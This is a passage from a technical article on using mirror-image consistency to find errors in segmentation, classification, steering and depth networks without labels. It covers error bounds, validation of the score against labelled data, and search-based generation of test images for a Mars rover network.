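Most images do not contain every class that a network can predict, and the way absent classes are scored can change the result a lot. The 0.58 for the four-pixel strip leaves out any class that appears in neither mask. Suppose the network can also predict soil, bedrock and "other". If the tester's software gives each of these absent classes an overlap of 1, the flip agreement rises to 0.83. If it gives them 0, the agreement falls to 0.23. Using 0 is a mistake, because two identical masks would then score less than 1, and a search for low agreement would favour images with few classes. Attaoui and Pastore's formula averages over all classes of interest but does not define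 the overlap for an absent class, so a tester has to check what the software does.

A class that appears in only one of the masks is a harder problem, because its overlap is normally 0. If one mask is all sand and the other is all sand except for a single pixel of rock, the overlap is close to 1 for sand and 0 for rock. The agreement is then about 0.5, even in an image with hundreds of thousands of pixels.

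Wang and colleagues ignore any class that is missing from the ground truth, even if the network predicts it, so that a few stray pixels don't affect the score too much. In their example, four pixels have correct classes 0, 0, 1, 1 and predicted classes 0, 2, 1, 3. The usual rule gives an mIoU of 0.25, and theirs gives 0.5. On real benchmarks, their rule raised one network's average score from 56% to 70% on the Cityscapes street scenes, and from 20% to 47% on ADE20K, which has 150 classes.

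Their rule makes sense when one mask is the ground truth, but a flip check has no such mask. Swapping the two masks in their example would drop the score from 0.5 to 0.25, so the flip agreement would depend on which prediction the tester chose as the reference. For a flip check, it is better to keep the usual rule and save the overlap for each class along with the average, so that anyone reviewing a low score can see whether a stray pixel caused it.

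### What two different labels prove

If an image and its mirror image have the same correct label but a network labels them differently, at least one of its labels is wrong. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) apply the same reasoning to models whose outputs nobody can verify in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, and note that a single counterexample is enough to show an error.

Attaoui and Pastore see this as an advantage that flipping images has over measuring a network's uncertainty, because a network can be uncertain about an image and still get it right.

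The argument also gives a minimum error rate for a whole test set. Here is an invented example, in which a classifier labels 1,000 images and their mirror images:

| Label on the source image | Label on the mirror image | Images | Do the labels differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 865 | No |
| Wrong | Right | 35 | Yes |
| Right | Wrong | 35 | Yes |
| Wrong | Wrong, with a different label | 10 | Yes |
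| Wrong | Wrong, with the same label | 55 | No |

The tester sees only that the labels differ on 80 images. Each of these images accounts for at least one wrong label, so at least 80 of the 2,000 labels are wrong. This is an error rate of at least 4%, or half of the 8% disagreement rate. In general,

$$\text{mean error} \geq \tfrac{1}{2} \times \text{disagreement rate},$$

where the mean error is the average of the error rates on the source images and on the mirror images. In the example, the mean error is really 10%, because the network makes 100 mistakes on each set.

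*Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote* (2020) gives an exact version for tasks with two classes. The rate at which two classifiers are both wrong equals their mean error minus half their disagreement rate. A rate cannot be negative, so the mean error must be at least half the disagreement rate. The paper applies this to groups of classifiers that vote, and notes that the disagreement rate can be estimated from unlabelled data. In a flip check, the two classifiers are the network and the same network with its input flipped.

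A tester can use the minimum number of mistakes to reject a network without any labels. Suppose the network must be at least 97% accurate on both the 1,000 source images and their mirror images. It can then make at most 30 mistakes on each set, or 60 in total. But 80 disagreements require at least 80 mistakes, so the network has failed. If the requirement were 95%, the network could make up to 100 mistakes in total, and 80 disagreements alone would not prove that it had failed.

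*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) builds alarms of this type for classifiers in general. An alarm goes off if no possible set of correct answers would let every classifier meet the required accuracy. In one example, two graders compared 25 pairs of chatbot answers, choosing the first answer, the second or a tie each time. The totals for each choice alone showed that at least one grader was less than about 46% accurate on at least one type of answer.

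All of this assumes that the network always gives the same output for the same image. Fluri and colleagues point out that a model with a random component can give contradictory outputs for identical inputs. If such a model's outputs for an image and its mirror image contradict each other, at least one is still wrong, but the flip may not be the cause. Running the network twice on each source image shows how much of the disagreement comes from randomness.

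### Which of the two outputs is wrong

The minimum of 4% applies to the two sets of images together. The disagreements don't prove that the network made any mistakes on the source images, because all 80 mistakes could be on the mirror images. In the invented example, the network labels the original photograph correctly and gets only the mirror image wrong in 35 of the 80 flagged cases. In a car, such a mistake would be harmless in itself. The monitor built by Ayerdi and colleagues, for instance, never sends the output for the flipped image to the steering.

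The score does not show which output is wrong. Flip agreement and the steering score are the same for an image and its mirror image, because swapping the two only swaps the outputs being compared. KL divergence does change when the images are swapped, but only because its formula is asymmetric.

Suppose some labelled images show that the network is equally accurate on source images and mirror images. The number of images it gets wrong only on the source must then equal the number it gets wrong only on the mirror image, so at least half of the flagged images have a wrong source label. In the example, 45 out of 80 do, or 56%. The error rate on the source images alone must also be at least half the disagreement rate, or 4% in the example.

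It is reasonable to expect equal accuracy if every image is as likely to occur as its mirror image. If the network is less accurate on mirror images, the flags become much less useful. Suppose it mislabelled another 60 mirror images whose originals it labelled correctly. The check would then flag 140 images, still including only 45 source errors, so about two in three flags would be false alarms.

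### Errors that cause no disagreement

The check finds 45 of the 100 source errors and misses the other 55, which are consistent errors. A classifier that mistakes huskies for wolves because of the snow behind them will probably make the same mistake in the mirror image, which has the same snow. Wrong labels in the training data can have the same effect. If every husky in the training data was labelled a wolf, the network will have learned to call huskies wolves whichever way they face. A flip is more likely to expose errors that depend on direction or position, and close decisions that a small change can reverse.

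Corrada-Emmanuel points out that two classifiers that agree on everything could both be wrong every time. If the network in the table were right on both images in 420 cases instead of 865, and made the same mistake on both in 500 cases instead of 55, the tester would still see 80 disagreements, but the error rate on the source images would rise from 10% to 54.5%.

This gap can't be filled by assuming that the network's errors on the two images are independent, because both images show the same scene. If the errors were independent, a network with a 10% error rate on each set would get both images wrong in about 10 cases out of 1,000, but in the table it does so in 65. With an 8% disagreement rate, assuming independence would give an estimated error rate of about 4%, when the true rate is 10%.

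Consistent errors also matter if someone uses agreement to choose training data. *Forehead ROI Localization under Real-World Imaging Degradations via Cross-View Pseudo-Labeling* keeps predictions that are confident and consistent, then trains on them as if they were labels. It notes that agreement between the two views does not guarantee a match with the ground truth. In the 1,000-image example, the labels agree on 920 images but are wrong on 55 of them, or 6%. That is lower than the 10% error rate across all the source images, but training on the remaining mistakes could reinforce them.

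Although the check misses more than half of the source errors, it can still save a lot of work. A person would find about 8 source errors in 80 random images, compared with 45 in the 80 flagged images. The number of errors a flip check catches in practice has to be measured.

### What a distance between angles or masks proves

Steering angles and masks can be wrong by varying amounts, so it is useful to know the minimum size of the errors. This minimum comes from the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour through a third point, here the unknown correct output, is never shorter than the direct route.

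Write *d* for the distance between two outputs. The error on the source image is *d*(*h*(*x*), *f*(*x*)). Mirroring both masks, or negating both angles, leaves the distance between them unchanged, so this error is also the distance from *M*(*h*(*x*)) to *M*(*f*(*x*)). If the flip is valid for the task, *M*(*f*(*x*)) is the correct output for the mirror image. Going from one prediction to the other by way of this correct output therefore gives

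$$\underbrace{d\big(M(h(x)),\, h(T(x))\big)}_{\text{disagreement}} \;\leq\; \underbrace{d\big(h(x),\, f(x)\big)}_{\text{source error}} + \underbrace{d\big(h(T(x)),\, f(T(x))\big)}_{\text{error on the copy}}.$$

For steering, a disagreement of 7 degrees means the two errors add up to at least 7 degrees, so at least one of them is 3.5 degrees or more. If the correct angle on the source image is 12 degrees left, the source output is correct and the copy's output is off by 7 degrees. If the correct angle is 8.5 degrees left, each output is off by 3.5 degrees.

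For masks, the distance is 1 − mIoU. The overlap for a single class is usually called the Jaccard index outside computer vision. The botanist Paul Jaccard introduced it in 1901 to compare the plants found in different places. Mathematicians have proved in several ways that one minus this index obeys the triangle inequality. Bădică and Bădică (2026), in *On the Triangle Inequality for the Jaccard Distance in Arbitrary Lattices*, trace the proofs back to 1971 and build on a short one that Gilbert published in 1972. For a single class, Gilbert's proof goes roughly as follows.

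Let *A* be the pixels that the mirrored source mask assigns to the class, *B* the pixels that the mask of the mirror image assigns to it, and *G* the pixels that really belong to it in the mirror image. Let *U* be all the pixels in at least one of these sets. Replacing the denominator |*A* ∪ *B*| with the larger |*U*| can only increase the distance between *A* and *B*:

$$1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} \;\leq\; \frac{|U| - |A \cap B|}{|U|}.$$

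The distance between *A* and *G* is the number of pixels in exactly one of them, divided by |*A* ∪ *G*|. Replacing the denominator with |*U*| cannot increase this distance, and the same is true for *G* and *B*, so it is enough to compare the numerators. The right-hand side above counts the pixels of *U* that are not in both *A* and *B*. If such a pixel is in just one of *A* and *B*, *G* differs from exactly one of them there, so the pixel counts once towards the two errors. If it is in neither, it is in *G* and counts twice. The errors therefore add up to at least the distance between *A* and *B*.

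Averaging over the classes gives the result for whole masks:

$$(1 - \text{mIoU on the source}) + (1 - \text{mIoU on the copy}) \;\geq\; 1 - \text{flip agreement}.$$

This depends on how the tester treats absent classes. *A note on the triangle inequality for the Jaccard distance* (Kosub, 2016) defines the overlap of two empty sets as 1. If the tester does the same and always averages over the same list of classes, the inequality holds for every class and therefore for the average. The average also satisfies the inequality under the usual rule of skipping classes that appear in neither mask, by the same argument as above but counting classes instead of pixels. Both results require the tester to give a class that appears in only one mask an overlap of 0, and to use the same rule for the errors as for the agreement.

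The inequality can fail under Wang and colleagues' rule. Suppose a strip of four pixels is all sand, and the network marks one pixel of the source strip as rock but gets the mirrored strip right. Their rule ignores rock when scoring the source prediction against the ground truth, because the ground truth has none, so the error is 0.25 for the source strip and 0 for the mirrored one. Rock does count when the source prediction is the reference, so one minus the flip agreement is 0.625, more than the two errors combined. A tester who relied on the inequality would overstate the errors.

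In the earlier strip, the flip agreement was 0.58, so the two errors must add up to at least 0.42. Three possible ground truths show how differently the errors can be divided:

| Correct mask for the mirrored strip | Source error | Error on the copy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sand, sand, rock, rock | 0 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Sand, rock, rock, rock | 0.42 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Rock, rock, rock, rock | 0.75 | 0.63 | 1.38 |

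In the last row, both predictions wrongly mark pixel 1 as sand. This consistent error adds nothing to the disagreement. A real mask can easily contain both consistent and inconsistent errors, such as a rock that the network misses in both images and another that it misses in only one.

### Choosing a threshold that proves something

The triangle inequality also lets engineers derive a pass-or-fail threshold from the error they can tolerate. If steering errors of up to 3 degrees are acceptable, two acceptable outputs can disagree by at most 6 degrees, so a disagreement of 7 degrees proves that at least one output is unacceptable. If a mask needs an mIoU of at least 0.8 against the ground truth, its error can be at most 0.2, so two acceptable masks must have a flip agreement of at least 0.6. An agreement of 0.79 therefore does not prove that either mask failed.

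KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, so it provides no such threshold. A tester who wants one for class probabilities can use half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. This distance obeys the inequality, and an output's error under it is the probability assigned to the wrong classes. For the image whose probability of "cat" fell from 0.99 to 0.6, the distance is 0.39, so the two outputs must together assign a probability of at least 0.39 to wrong classes. If the image does show a cat, the total is 0.01 + 0.4 = 0.41, and the predicted label is correct both times.

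## Checking that the score tracks real errors

A disagreement can prove that a network made a mistake, but a search for disagreement will return the wrong images unless those with the most disagreement are also the ones on which the network does worst. Researchers check this by comparing the score with the true errors on labeled images.

For classifiers, researchers usually report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen misclassified image has a higher score than a randomly chosen correctly classified one, with a tie counting as half. For example, if two misclassified images score 0.9 and 0.3, and three correctly classified ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the misclassified image has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A score unrelated to errors gives an AUROC of about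 0.5, and a score that ranks every misclassified image above every correctly classified one gives 1.

### Image classifiers

A classifier's confidence, the probability it assigns to the class it picks, already serves as a warning sign of errors without extra computation. A flip score has to predict errors better than confidence does to justify running the network twice.

Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2018), in *Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations*, compared ways to detect the errors of a classifier that sorts photographs into ten classes with about 70% accuracy. Low confidence had an AUROC of 0.807, and the KL divergence between the outputs on an image and its mirror image had an AUROC of 0.809. The other transformations did worse, with 0.798 for higher contrast, 0.797 for blur, 0.787 for a change in brightness and 0.708 for removing the colour.

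Bahat and colleagues extended the comparison to more classifiers. These are their AUROC values for ordinary errors:

| Images and classifier | Confidence | Flip score | Trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 (10 classes) | 0.806 | 0.814 | 0.846 |
| STL-10, adversarially trained | 0.813 | 0.801 | 0.868 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 0.834 | 0.835 | 0.864 |
| CIFAR-100, adversarially trained | 0.842 | 0.825 | 0.869 |
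| ImageNet, top label | 0.842 | 0.852 | 0.875 |
| ImageNet, top five labels | 0.806 | 0.823 | 0.884 |

The flip score beat confidence on the ordinary classifiers, but never by more than 0.017. It did worse than confidence on the two classifiers that were trained further on images altered to fool them. The two scores probably do about equally well because they detect many of the same errors. When a classifier assigns two classes nearly equal probabilities, its confidence is low, and flipping the image can easily change its prediction.

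They don't overlap completely, though. Bahat and Shakhnarovich show two photographs that their classifier labelled with almost total confidence, one correctly and one incorrectly. When they transformed the photographs, the probabilities changed a lot for the incorrectly labelled one and stayed much the same for the other.

The trained detector in the last column is a small neural network that predicts whether the classifier is wrong. Its inputs are the classifier's scores for the most likely classes, on the original image and on five transformed copies, including the flip. It did best in every row, but it needs labelled examples for training. Only part of its advantage comes from the transformations. On ImageNet's top labels, Bahat and Shakhnarovich got an AUROC of 0.866 from a detector given only the scores for the original image, so the five copies added 0.009. The copies helped more on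 STL-10, where the AUROC was 0.813 with the original image alone, 0.834 with the flip added and 0.846 with all five copies.

The transformed copies also helped with unfamiliar objects. In another experiment, Bahat and Shakhnarovich trained a classifier on eight of the ten STL-10 classes and tested it on all ten, so any label it gave to an image from the two missing classes was wrong. Over ten choices of the missing classes, the average AUROC was 0.715 for confidence, 0.716 for a detector without transformed copies and 0.762 for one with them. This is encouraging for a search that generates unusual images, although the experiment did not test the flip score by itself.

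The share of flagged images that are real errors depends partly on how often the network is wrong, which AUROC does not measure. Suppose a threshold flags 70% of misclassified images and 15% of correctly classified ones. If the network is 81% accurate, as the ImageNet classifier was for its top label, then 1,000 images contain 190 errors. The threshold flags 133 of these errors and about 122 correctly classified images, so just over half of the flagged images are real errors. At 95.5% accuracy, the same threshold would flag about 32 errors and 143 correctly classified images, so fewer than one in five flagged images would be real errors.

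All of these results are for images that nobody designed to fool the check. Someone who knows how the check works can build an image for which the network gives matching but wrong outputs on the original and its mirror image.

### Driving networks

Ayerdi and colleagues tested flips on the small rover that follows coloured tape and on DAVE-2, an Nvidia steering network that drove in a simulator. They recorded drives in which the vehicle left the road and counted how often the monitor raised an alarm beforehand.

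They made the rover fail in three ways. In the first, they applied a filter such as noise, blur or artificial fog to the camera images after about 20 seconds of normal driving. In the second, they changed the surroundings, for example by covering the tape, shining a torch or putting an obstacle on the track. In the third, they gave the rover a faulty network, which they had trained with a bad learning rate, noisy images or some random steering angles. For DAVE-2, they used existing recordings of simulated bad weather and faulty networks. The flip check caught these shares of the failures:

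| | Rover, circuit 1 | Rover, circuit 2 | DAVE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image filters (rover) or weather (DAVE-2) | 35% | 65% | 54% |
| Changed surroundings | 44% | 56% | not tested |
| Faulty network | 100% | 100% | 43% |
| False alarms in normal driving | 0% | 10% | 20% |

On the rover, the mirror-image comparison caught at least as large a share of each type of failure as any other monitor in the study. An ensemble of ten networks, which raises an alarm when the networks disagree, caught only 53% and 33% of the faulty-network failures.

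The monitor's perfect score for faulty networks is partly due to their longer recordings, since an alarm at any point in a recording counted as a success. A rover with a faulty network drove for about 40 seconds on the first circuit and 20 on the second before it left the track, while one with a filter or changed surroundings lasted about 7 and 5 seconds.

#### Problems that did not cause a failure

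Ayerdi and colleagues also recorded laps that the rover completed despite milder versions of the same problems. The flip check raised an alarm on 8% to 53% of these laps, depending on the problem and the circuit. A tester would count these alarms as false, although they may point to a network that is close to failing.

Whether a higher threshold would help depends on the type of problem. For faulty networks, the AUROC between failed and completed drives was 1.000 on both circuits. Every drive that ended off the track had a higher score than every drive that didn't, so the right threshold would have separated them. For image filters, the AUROC was 0.864 on the second circuit but only 0.396 on the first. On the first circuit, a filter that the rover coped with usually produced more disagreement than one that drove it off the track. No threshold could fix that, which makes it a bigger problem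 for a search than a badly chosen threshold.

#### Why the best transformation changes with the system

On DAVE-2, the flip check was barely better than guessing at detecting failures of faulty networks, with an AUROC of 0.544. A different transformation, which Ayerdi and colleagues call a contrast increase, had an AUROC of 0.938 and caught 88% of these failures. Both transformations had a 20% false alarm rate in normal driving on DAVE-2, so the difference did not come from one alarm being more sensitive overall. On the rover, the contrast increase caught 77% of failures, fewer than the flip.

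One possible explanation is the training data. DAVE-2 learned from about 16,500 images of a track and about 15,700 images of the same track in the opposite direction, so every bend appeared as both a left-hand and a right-hand bend. A faulty network trained on such balanced data may steer badly in the same way on both kinds of bend, in which case its outputs on an image and its mirror image would not disagree. This is only a guess, but researchers could test it by retraining the faulty networks without the images from the opposite direction.

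The "contrast increase" may work well because it actually changes colour. It sets the colour saturation of every pixel to 50 on a scale from 0 to 255, which removes the difference between vivid and dull areas. A faulty network that relies on vivid colours to find the road would steer differently.

The results for other monitors also varied between the two systems. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its training images, so it reproduces unfamiliar ones badly. The best autoencoder for DAVE-2 caught all of the bad-weather failures and 79% of the faulty-network failures, with a 17% false alarm rate. On the rover, the same type of autoencoder caught about 10% of the filter failures and none of the faulty-network failures.

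Ayerdi and colleagues conclude that a tester can run a preliminary evaluation on each system to narrow down which transformations to use. Based on their results, they would use only the flip for the rover, and the contrast change with added noise for DAVE-2.

### Depth maps and street scenes

A depth network estimates the distance to whatever each pixel of a photograph shows. In *On the uncertainty of self-supervised monocular depth estimation*, Poggi, Aleotti and colleagues (2020) tested whether flipping the image reveals the network's errors. They used photographs taken from a car, with laser measurements as the ground truth. They estimated depth for each photograph and its mirror image, flipped the second depth map back, and took the difference at every pixel.

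To test whether this difference was larger where the errors were larger, they removed the 2% of pixels with the largest difference, measured the average error of the rest, and repeated this until few pixels remained. If the difference tracks the errors, the average error should fall quickly. Removing pixels in order of their true error, largest first, gives the best possible result, and removing them at random gives no improvement on average.

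Measured by root mean square error, which gives extra weight to large mistakes, the flip difference achieved 13% to 23% of the best possible improvement, depending on how the network was trained. Measured by relative error, it achieved 21% to 36%. Networks trained to predict their own uncertainty did much better, reaching 39% to 72% by root mean square error with the best method for each type of training. Disagreement among eight separately trained networks did better than the flip when the networks were trained on pairs of cameras, but worse than both the flip and removing pixels at random when they were trained on single-camera video.

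This test measured errors in the average of the two depth maps. A system that averages over flips always passes an ordinary flip check, but here the difference between the two maps before averaging still gave some indication of errors in the average. However, Poggi and colleagues ranked pixels within each image, so their results don't show that the images with the most disagreement overall have the worst depth maps, as a search requires.

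*Gradient-based Uncertainty for Monocular Depth Estimation* also used a flipped copy as a substitute for the true depth.

The 2022 paper compared this substitute with grey, noisy and rotated copies on indoor photographs. The true depth gave better uncertainty estimates than any of these substitutes on all three of the paper's error measures.

For segmentation, besides the Mars study, there is indirect evidence from active learning, in which a network's outputs determine which images a person labels next. In *Importance of Self-Consistency in Active Learning for Semantic Segmentation*, Golestaneh and Kitani (2020) chose parts of street scenes for labelling by adding the network's uncertainty on an image to its uncertainty on the mirror image. With 12% of the Cityscapes training data labelled, this gave an mIoU of 60.65%. Using the uncertainty on the original image alone gave 60.03%, and choosing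 at random gave 55.47%, so most of the gain over random choice came from ordinary uncertainty.

This is not a direct test of disagreement, because the method also ranks an image highly when the network is equally unsure about both versions and the two outputs agree. The choice of transformation mattered in a comparison on CamVid, another set of street scenes. Horizontal flips helped at all four labelling budgets, while vertical flips and rotations by 90 or 180 degrees gave worse results than no transformation. Golestaneh and Kitani suggest that vertical flips and these rotations produce conditions that don't exist in the dataset, such as a road above the sky.

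They also trained a network with a penalty for differences between its outputs on an image and its mirror image, which raised its mIoU on Cityscapes to 64.46%. A tester should ask whether the developers used such a penalty. It may well improve the network, but the remaining errors are more likely to be the same on both images, and comparing the outputs would miss those.

### When pooled results mislead

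*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) shows how easily a tester can overestimate a score. The study used text instead of images, but it had labels for a very large number of tests. It ran about 560,000 tests on three language models, using 36 metamorphic relations. One relation requires a model to give the same answer when the text is paraphrased.

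In about 53% of the tests, the relation held and the answer to the original text was correct. In 27%, the relation held but the original answer was wrong. In 11%, the relation failed although the original answer was correct, and in 10% the relation failed and the original answer was wrong. The relations therefore missed nearly three-quarters of the wrong original answers.

Still, a failed relation seems to be a useful warning. The original answer was wrong in 48% of the tests in which the relation failed, compared with 34% of those in which it held. But the difference almost disappears when the four tasks are separated:

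| Task | Wrong answers when the relation failed | Wrong answers when it held |
|---|---|---|
| Judging sentiment | 19% | 18% |
| Answering questions | 25% | 24% |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 32% | 28% |
| Naming the relation between two things | 88% | 86% |
| All tasks together | 48% | 34% |

These percentages come from rounded figures, so they could be off by a few points. The overall difference arises mainly because the last task had both the most wrong answers and the most failed relations. A failed relation was a sign that the test came from a hard task, but it was little help in identifying which answers within that task were wrong.

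Cho and colleagues checked 967 of the failed relations by hand and found that 62% revealed a real fault, though the fault could be in the answer to the changed text. Many of the false alarms came from changes that altered the text too much, such as a misspelling that made "capital" unrecognisable.

Pooled results could also mislead someone testing an image network. Suppose a terrain network does well on open sand and badly on rocky ground, and its outputs on an image and its mirror image also differ more on rocky ground. Across all images, this disagreement would track the errors well. But a search guided by disagreement would simply favor rocky scenes, and it might be no better than chance at finding the ones on which the network does worst.

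### Validating the score on a small labelled set

Because results vary so much between systems, a tester should check the score on the network being tested before starting a search. In the example below, the network fails on 30 of 300 labelled images.

1. Choose the images at random from those that the network did not train on, since a network usually makes fewer mistakes on its training images. They should resemble the images that the search will produce. If the search will use generated images but the labels are all for real photographs, ask an expert to label a few dozen generated images as well.

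2. Decide what counts as a failure before looking at any scores, for example an mIoU below 0.6 against the ground truth. Then run the deployed network on each image and record its error. Record the disagreement using whichever network will guide the search. Keep the errors on the mirror images separate, because a score that tracks only those will not find failures on the original images.

3. Calculate the AUROC, treating failures as the wrong images. For masks and angles, also calculate Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the images by disagreement with their order by error. It is 1 if the two orders are the same and about 0 if they are unrelated. Plot the images too, since a few extreme ones can hide a weak relationship among the rest.

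4. Estimate how much the result could vary by chance. Draw 300 images from the set at random, allowing repeats, and recalculate the AUROC. Do this 1,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. With 30 failures, an AUROC of 0.75 would typically have a range of about 0.65 to 0.85. That is enough to show that the score beats guessing, but far too wide to detect the 0.01 by which flips beat confidence on ImageNet.

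5. Rank the same images by the network's confidence, averaged over the pixels if the output is a mask. Count the failures among the first 30 images in each ranking, so that neither score benefits from flagging more images. Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026), in *EvoEye*, make a similarly fair comparison between driving monitors by setting each one to the same false alarm rate of 5%. If the two rankings find different failures, try adding each image's two ranks together.

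6. Repeat the comparison within groups of similar images, such as sandy and rocky scenes. If the score works only when the groups are combined, it is mostly detecting the type of scene.

7. Look closely at the 30 images with the most disagreement, because a search will produce more like them. Thirty images chosen at random would contain about three failures. If the top 30 contain 15, the score is finding failures at five times the rate of chance. If they contain four, it is hardly helping. Then look at the failures with the least disagreement, which show what kinds of errors the search is likely to miss.

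8. If the flip does badly, try other transformations on half of the labelled images and confirm the best one on the other half. Otherwise, the winner may simply have been lucky on those images. Repeat the whole check whenever the developers retrain the network, since retraining can change both its errors and how often it disagrees with itself.

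## Using the score to steer a search for new test images

Once the score has passed this check, a search algorithm can use it to find failures on images that nobody has collected. ORBIT varies the image and always applies the same flip. Some testing tools instead keep the image fixed and vary the transformation, for example by trying many combinations of rotation and blur on one photograph.

### Searching over transformations

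*DeepEvolution* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2019) searches for transformations that make a network misclassify labelled pictures of digits or everyday objects. Each candidate is a list of numbers that set an image's contrast, brightness, blur, sharpness and noise, and how far to shift, scale, shear or rotate it. The tool rejects transformed images that look too different from the original.

The fitness in this search measures neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that the tests have activated, rather than error or disagreement. Neurons that no earlier test activated have a weight of 1, and those that the original image left inactive have a weight of 0.1. Ben Braiek and Khomh tried seven search algorithms on 50 images of digits. Coverage rose from 45% to between 87% and 95%, but it predicted the number of errors poorly. Two of the algorithms reached 94.9% and 94.7% coverage, yet one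 found 488 misclassified images and the other 1,567.

In *Searching for Quality*, Applis, Panichella and Marang (2023) tested Code2Vec, a network that suggests names for pieces of Java code. Their genetic algorithm rewrote the code without changing what it does, for instance by adding an unused variable or a condition that is always true. Their fitness was closer to what a tester wants: the change in the F1 score, which measures how well the words in the suggested name match those in the real one. The search lowered the average F1 score from 0.50 to 0.40, while random rewriting lowered it to 0.47. The search needs the real names, so it would not help a tester without labels. *Evaluating and Enhancing Segmentation Model Robustness with Metamorphic Testing* (2025) has the same limitation, because its genetic algorithm compares each predicted mask with the correct one.

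Applis and colleagues also wanted large drops in F1 from only a few rewrites, and combined the two goals in a weighted sum. But the drop grew roughly in proportion to the number of rewrites, so the sum stayed almost constant and the search did little better than random. They suggested treating the goals as separate objectives in future work.

In *Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software*, Yousaf, Arrieta and colleagues (2026) guided a search without using labels in the fitness function. They tested CLIP and BLIP, two models that could help an underwater robot recognise rubbish. The search looks for combinations of up to six small changes, such as a rotation of up to 5 degrees, that change the output as much as possible and the image as little as possible. For CLIP, it beat random search on 16 of 30 images and did worse on one, with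 no clear difference on the rest. For BLIP, it did better on 11 and worse on seven. Yousaf and colleagues think large changes in BLIP's output are easier to find, so guiding the search would help less. *TESTNAV* (2026) is another multi-objective search over combinations of image changes.

These tools have nothing to search over when the transformation is a flip, because each image has only one mirror image. Tools that start from existing photographs also cannot test the network on views that no camera has captured. To search over images, a tester needs a way to generate them. *DiffGAN* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025) used a generative network to search for images on which two classifiers disagree, whereas ORBIT needs only one network.

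### From rover position to realistic image

ORBIT's search varies the rover's position and orientation. Attaoui and Pastore rendered the views with MarsSim, a simulator they built with the Unreal game engine. Unlike PANGU, MarsSim can output the correct mask, so they could check the results afterwards.

The second network, which makes the renderings look real, is a generative adversarial network, or GAN. In a GAN, one network produces images while another tries to tell them from real ones, and the two train against each other. ORBIT uses CycleGAN, a type of GAN that learns to translate between two collections of images without being told which images correspond. Attaoui and Pastore trained it on 15,453 renderings and 16,064 real Mars photographs. During training, CycleGAN translates each image into the other style and back, and is penalized for differences from the original. This discourages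 it from producing a plausible photograph that ignores the rendering.

ORBIT's predecessor, DESIGNATE, used a different GAN, Pix2PixHD, which learns from matched pairs of images. No real photograph matches a MarsSim rendering, because the simulated landscape does not exist on Mars. But the real photographs in the AI4MARS dataset come with masks, so Attaoui, Pastore and Briand (2024), in *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations*, trained Pix2PixHD to turn masks into photographs. During the search, they gave it the correct masks from the simulator.

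Pix2PixHD receives a mask that marks which pixels should show rock. CycleGAN has to infer this from the rendering, and it may leave things out. For example, the search might turn the rover until a small rock comes into view, but CycleGAN might replace the rock with sand. The search would then have changed the settings without changing the test. If the tester scored the prediction against the simulator's mask, a correct prediction of "sand" would count as an error. Flip agreement avoids this false error because it compares two predictions for the same finished image, whether or not the rock appears in it.

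In the ORBIT study, Attaoui and Pastore compared ORBIT's fitnesses with DESIGNATE's using Pix2PixHD throughout, so that the type of GAN would not affect the comparison. They then repeated the ORBIT searches with CycleGAN. Only these later runs generated images without using the correct masks.

### Scoring each image

ORBIT next calculates the flip agreement for the realistic image, using the copy of the network that Attaoui and Pastore had retrained on flips. This becomes the accuracy fitness, which the search tries to minimise:

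$$F_{\text{acc}}(x) = \begin{cases} 2 & \text{if sky covers at least 70\% of } x \\ \text{flip agreement on } x & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Flip agreement is never above 1, so the penalty value of 2 is worse than any relevant image's score. Without this penalty, the search could favour views with only a thin strip of ground, where a few wrong pixels lower the agreement a lot. The limit on sky is as high as 70% because representatives of the European Space Agency said that views with that much sky are realistic.

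Other applications need their own definition of a relevant image. When Attaoui and colleagues tested a network on city streets, they applied the penalty to images without cars, images in which cars covered 40% or more of the view, and images taken from off the road.

DESIGNATE prints the sky rule's formula with the condition reversed, so it penalises the relevant images. The ORBIT version is correct. DESIGNATE could count sky pixels in the simulator's mask. A tester without masks may get a good enough estimate from the camera angle, or could use the network's own prediction, though that may be wrong on exactly the images the search is meant to find.

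The other fitness measures how similar an image is to those that the search has already saved in its archive. Comparing pixels would not work well, because turning the camera slightly moves every pixel while the scene stays much the same. Attaoui and colleagues instead pass each image through ResNet50, a network trained to classify everyday photographs, and extract a list of numbers that describes its content. If *d* is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between an image's list and the closest list in the archive, and *T* is a threshold, then

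$$F_{\text{sim}}(x) = \begin{cases} 2 & \text{if } d < T \\ \dfrac{1}{1 + d} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The search minimises this fitness too. With a threshold of 12, an image at a distance of 11 has a fitness of 2, one at 15 has 0.063 and one at 20 has 0.048.

Attaoui and Pastore set the threshold to the average distance between pairs of images in a random set of 1,000. DESIGNATE used the median, and its list of settings gives a threshold of 18. A tester should recalculate the threshold for each new simulator and GAN, since the distances depend on the images.

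### Why diversity needs its own objective

Suppose the network fails badly on one rock formation. A search that only minimises flip agreement will keep the candidates that show this formation and create new ones from their settings. After a few dozen generations, most of the images may show the same rocks from slightly different positions, and the engineers would learn little more from a hundred of them than from one.

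Attaoui and colleagues tested this by running DESIGNATE with its accuracy fitness alone:

| | Accuracy and similarity | Accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|
| Mars: median distance between images | 14.75 | 10.59 |
| Mars: median mIoU | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| City: median distance between images | 14.97 | 12.83 |
| City: median overlap for cars | 0.77 | 0.67 |

Without the similarity fitness, both the city and Mars images became less varied. The search found worse failures in the city but not on Mars, perhaps because it got stuck there in an area where the network's errors were only moderately bad. Part of the difference between the two versions may come from the archive, because the version with accuracy alone saved its images without filtering out similar ones.

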